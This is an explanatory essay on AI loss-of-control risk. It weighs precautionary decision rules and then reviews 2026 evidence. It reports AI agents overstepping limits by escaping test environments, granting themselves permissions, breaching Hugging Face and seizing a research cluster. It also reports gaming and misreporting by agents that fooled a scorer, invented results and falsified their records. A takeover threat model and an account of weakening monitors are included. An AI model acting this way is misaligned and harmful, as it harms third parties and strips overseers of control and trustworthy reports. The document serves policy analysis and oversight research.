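The threshold formula can reveal some of these hidden judgements. With the same cost and loss as before, someone who wants to be 50 per cent sure before acting is behaving as if q were about 2 per cent. For someone who wants to be 95 per cent sure, the figure is about 0.1 per cent. To justify these thresholds with a higher q, they would have to think that the rule costs far more than 1 or that the loss is far below 100. Someone who would act at 2 per cent is assuming that useful evidence will never arrive in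 time.

### When nobody can estimate the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction forecasts applies to this whole calculation. If nobody can justify a value of p for an unprecedented disaster, q is also hard to justify, and L may be even harder. If the loss is raised from 100 to a million, with q at 0.3, the rule becomes worth adopting when there is a one in 150,000 chance that the risk is real, a threshold that almost any frightening story could meet.

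The economist Charles Manski calls exact predictions "incredible certitude" when they rest on strong but unsupported assumptions. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) recommends that researchers report the range of answers the evidence allows, and that policymakers choose without pretending that one theory is true. Suppose people can agree only that p is between 5 and 20 per cent and that q is between 0.05 and 0.3. If L is 100 and e is 0.5, they can still reach some conclusions.

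| Cost of the rule | Threshold if q is 0.05 | Threshold if q is 0.3 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 0.7% | Act now |
| 1 | 29% | 6.4% | Depends on p and q |
| 10 | 83% | 45% | Wait |

They can adopt the cheap rule and reject the expensive one without settling their argument. Only the rule in the middle requires better estimates.

Some methods use no probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write that there is often little credible basis for choosing a starting probability. They would first discard any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. They see several reasonable methods for choosing among the remaining options, but no single best one.

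Maximin, which Gardiner defends under strict conditions, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest largest-possible regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice in hindsight. With the original numbers, a government that acts on an unreal risk has a regret of 1. One that waits too long on a real risk loses 100 when it could have lost 51, a regret of 49. Acting is therefore the better choice under both methods.

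Maximin and minimax regret can disagree about expensive rules. Suppose that a rule costs 30, as a long halt to AI development might, and would halve a loss of 100 if the danger is real. The worst outcome of acting is 80 (the cost of the rule plus half the loss) and the worst outcome of waiting is 100, so maximin favours the halt. But the greatest regret from acting is 30, if the danger was never real, and the greatest regret from waiting is 20, if it was. Minimax regret therefore favours waiting. It gives weight to what society gives up by acting, which Sunstein criticised maximin for neglecting.

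Minimax regret can still support strong action. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied it to 100 climate-economic models, without agreed probabilities for which model was right, and favoured faster emissions cuts. But the researchers built those models from decades of published work. An analyst studying loss of control would have to invent many of the scenarios and guess the size of each loss. The analyst could then change the recommendation by adding one extreme scenario, without any new evidence that it was likely.

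## Whether evidence of loss of control can arrive in time

The case for acting early depends heavily on q, the chance that convincing evidence of a real danger comes too late for a rule to help. The evidence on loss of control changed a great deal during 2026, and the dates give some idea of how long people took to notice and governments took to respond.

### From the February report to the July attack

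In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. They had evidence only from before December 2025.

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning that the models write out as they work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the company's security and monitoring. It expected agents to become substantially more able to do so within months.

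Technically, this is compatible with the February judgement, because a small group of agents that a company can find and shut down is not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. But the two statements have different implications for a government. Waiting seems safe if systems cannot pose the risk, but if they can probably start such a group and not sustain it, somebody should check again soon.

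METR had also gathered cases of agents misbehaving. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention, and 25 of them involved both overstepping the task and some form of deception. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the cases include agents that left test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, invented results or covered their tracks.

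The 44 incidents on METR's list can't be turned into a rate, because METR adds cases as it finds them and nobody has published how many tasks the agents carried out in the same period. Forty-four incidents would be alarming in ten thousand tasks but much less so in ten billion. The list does establish that agents from several developers sometimes do this, which was harder to say in February.

On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence was growing that some already break them. Ten days later, OpenAI models that had left their isolated test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack the company.

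### A warning that may be the last

Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR investigate the attack, regards it as a major warning and thinks it may be the last clear one. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some gave up on their own tasks to help the group, and some worked on falsifying the record of what they had done. Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had each broken out separately.

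Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was one agent taking a shortcut on one task. Cotra thinks the July attack was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. If agents' behaviour worsened by the same amount again, they might try hard to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside the company, and she thinks they will probably be able to do so within about six months. They could then bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to catch them.

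She expects little further warning because the July agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not people, and left plenty of traces for human investigators. Agents trying to fool the investigators too could be much more careful, and a company might also choose not to disclose what it found.

That last argument is stronger than the claim about distance. "More than half the way" isn't a measurement, because nobody has a scale that runs from cheating on a test to taking over a company, and one large jump doesn't establish that another will follow. The six-month forecast, which runs to about the end of February 2027, is more specific but hard to check, because a group of agents that stays hidden looks the same from outside as no group.

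### Reasons to read less into it

OpenAI also calls the attack a "warning shot", but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides most of the evidence for a less alarming interpretation. The models ran with reduced safeguards, and some could use far more computing effort than OpenAI's customers can. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. The agents were trying to score well on the test rather than to gain power. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

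OpenAI later tested how often models try to break into computer systems during this kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

These are good reasons to doubt that a customer's chatbot is about to do the same, but some are weaker than they first appear. Testers routinely remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so the conditions of July will recur. A company that cuts the rate of such attacks a hundredfold will still see just as many if it runs a hundred times as many agents. The agents' narrow goal is also a reason for concern, because they attacked a real company over something as trivial as a test score. The attack gained them nothing, since OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they anticipated. The best argument for calm is that the damage was limited, but the agents had no reason to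 do more.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the idea that the models went wrong. They argue that OpenAI set a fixed goal, took away the legitimate ways to reach it and left its rules weak, so harmful shortcuts became "the logical route". They also warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as the thoughts of a humanlike mind. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, worry that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour may end up helping the company defend itself.

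Tucker and colleagues are right that a company has to answer for what its systems do, and they think corporate liability is reason enough to act, without any contested claim about catastrophe. But if harmful shortcuts are the logical result of hard goals and weak rules, more such attacks should follow wherever developers set hard goals, which is close to what Cotra fears. Liability works for Hugging Face, which still exists and can go to court. But liability could only help prevent an irreversible loss of control by deterring companies beforehand, and the damage might far exceed what any company could pay.

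Others suspected that OpenAI's announcement was a publicity exercise. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The suspicion is reasonable because AI companies benefit from looking powerful. But Hugging Face had disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI took responsibility for it, so the evidence that the breach happened does not depend on OpenAI's word.

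### Propensity and catastrophe

The attack is much better evidence about propensity than anything available in February. No human directed the individual steps, and because the target was real, a sceptic cannot easily argue that the agents were playing along with a story. OpenAI quotes some agents that noted in their reasoning that the attack might be unauthorised and went ahead anyway, and others that called it unethical and refused. The tendency therefore exists, but it varies even among agents in the same tests.

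These agents also knew they were in a test, and thinking about how it was scored led them to behave worse. The usual worry is that evaluation awareness makes a model behave better.

The attack is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. It cannot show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use, because so much about the conditions was unusual. The agents did not have to survive a determined attempt to stop them, since OpenAI began shutting the tests down once it noticed something wrong. They also did not try to do damage that would threaten a country, let alone humanity. But the attack weakens part of the support for the February judgement, which relied on agents losing track of long tasks and failing to adapt to unexpected obstacles. The July agents, working together, persisted for days and got around repeated obstacles.

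Whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. In September the UN panel defined it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI was arguably in that situation for a week or more in July, because it could not stop an attack it did not know about. The situation did not meet the February definition, which requires there to be no clear way to regain control.

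The attack should raise an estimate of the danger only to the extent that such an attack is more likely if the danger is real. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent estimate that AI will eventually escape human control. If such an attack is three times as likely when that is true as when it is false, the estimate should rise to 25 per cent. If almost any capable model would do the same on an impossible test with weak supervision, the attack might be only 1.2 times as likely, and the estimate should rise to about 12 per cent. Cotra and Tucker agree on most of the facts but disagree about something like this ratio, which nobody can yet measure.

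### How long each step took

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent doing things that its test did not allow |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own models |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
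| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its assessment |

Almost four months passed between the first signs and the first assessment by an official scientific body. That is quick for such a body but slow compared with the progress of AI agents. By the measure the UN panel cites, it can take agents as little as four months to double the length of the software tasks they can complete.

Much of the early delay came from failures in OpenAI's monitoring and response rather than from the limits of science. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It thinks its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It also accepts that it should have responded earlier to the signs in May. A company can correct both failures without a new theory of how models come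 to misbehave, so part of q is under human control.

The model behind most of the attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release check would have come too late or not at all. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had argued a few weeks earlier that regular assessments of a whole company were much more promising for this kind of risk. But even a good company assessment can be out of date within months. METR's own assessment closed in March, and OpenAI began training the models concerned in May and June.

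### What official bodies changed

The UN panel made the attack the subject of its first thematic brief, a short report that it can issue between its main ones. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), opens by warning that stopping this attack does not ensure that people will keep control of more capable systems. The panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was lacking, but it considers it more serious that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It adds that the usual approach to keeping AI systems safe is coming apart.

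The brief itself, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is more restrained. According to the panel's summary, it gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations. The panel also declined to treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable, which would be a mistake. It did raise the subject's place on its agenda by choosing it first, and a body that may not prescribe policy can do little more.

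Two days later Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He had also chaired the February report, which stated that current systems lacked the capabilities. The contrast is partly due to the occasion, because a speech to diplomats can be an appeal, while a report by more than 100 experts has to be acceptable to all of them. The speech was a change in rhetoric and committed no government to anything.

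After agents in one of its own cyber tests acted against real people, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing at the end of September, after adding live monitoring and redesigning some tests. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans to work with companies on risks that now arise while they are still developing a model. The institute stressed that it did not want to impose requirements. Its staff are giving more attention to control, but British developers have no new duty as a result.

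The American centre for testing AI published its October guidance on control incidents while its instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" remained unchanged. After July, an official could argue that some control risks had become demonstrable and so fell within the centre's existing mandate. Acting on that argument would be a response to evidence, but it would leave out any form of the risk that had not yet produced an incident.

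In the United States, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general also opened inquiries, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Most of these investigators will consider whether a company broke existing law, not how much priority loss of control deserves. The Senate inquiry is broader, since Josh Hawley's announcement mentioned the "existential risk" of AI products. But the attack cannot explain Hawley's interest, because he had already co-sponsored a bill that covered loss of control.

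California went furthest towards changing its powers. In November, the Governor proposed emergency shutdowns and compulsory testing, but these are still only recommendations.

Europe's code of practice already listed loss of control among the risks that companies must assess. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames, because OpenAI used it only internally. A risk can therefore rank high on an official list even if the law doesn't cover the system that demonstrates it.

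### More incidents, weaker monitoring

Incidents are making the risk easier to see, and companies that have been embarrassed once are watching more closely. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report for Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

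If both trends continue, the number of recorded incidents will become a poor guide to the danger. Suppose agents cause 100 serious incidents in one year and monitors catch 40 per cent of them, so officials hear of 40. The next year agents cause 200, but monitors catch only 15 per cent, so officials hear of 30. The recorded number has fallen by a quarter even though the actual number has doubled. Officials could not tell from the recorded number alone whether this had happened or the models had become better behaved.

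A company may report little misbehaviour by its AI agents because its monitors missed it. Officials can partly guard against this by asking for the detection rate as well as the count. The company can estimate that rate by planting known misbehaviour in its agents' ordinary work and measuring how much the monitors find. Planted misbehaviour may be easier to find than real misbehaviour, but even a rough estimate would show whether a low count can be trusted at all.

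The chance of getting a useful warning may therefore be highest now and decline later. This is a reason to collect evidence early, while researchers can still learn a good deal from models' written reasoning. It is a weaker reason to impose burdensome restrictions, because researchers might find better ways to monitor models, and companies can also limit what agents can access.

### Who holds the evidence

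Almost everything the public knows about the July attack comes from the two companies involved or from investigators working with OpenAI's permission. In the first days, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, urged OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no timetable. OpenAI published the report about five weeks after its first admission.

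OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate, and gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work with their unedited reasoning. This access was unusually generous, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. By OpenAI's own account, the agents turned back towards the company's internal systems from 13 to 19 July and gained full control of one research cluster. The route to a takeover that Cotra fears starts inside an AI company, so the outside investigators did not examine most of the week most relevant to it. She recalls that they discovered the agents' efforts to falsify their records only on the second-to-last day of the investigation, which suggests that a shorter one could easily have missed them.

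Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found these limits more frightening than the attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' either. (The shorter post that OpenAI published alongside it does quote some of the models' reasoning.)

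Forlini noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the prompt it gave the agents. Seeing it might help outsiders settle the argument between Cotra and Tucker. If the prompt clearly forbade the agents to touch outside systems, they disobeyed it, and the case for misalignment is stronger. If it told them to succeed and said little else, more of the blame belongs to the people who wrote it.

A developer is also the first to classify its own incidents. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it initially understood the attack mainly as a security issue and only later traced it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. If it had stopped at the first explanation, officials might have classified the attack as a cybersecurity incident and learned nothing from it about loss of control.

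METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least to review them in depth. According to The Decoder, these researchers would need to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour. They could then test a developer's explanation by checking whether the behaviour returns under slightly different conditions or disappears after the proposed fix.

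METR's own work shows that evaluators are far from being able to insist on this. In the assessment it published in May, companies could redact non-public information and could withdraw without any announcement. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected these decisions. It stands by its findings, and its openness about the terms is a reason to trust them. All four named companies stayed to the end, but under those terms a government has no way to know whether another company withdrew.
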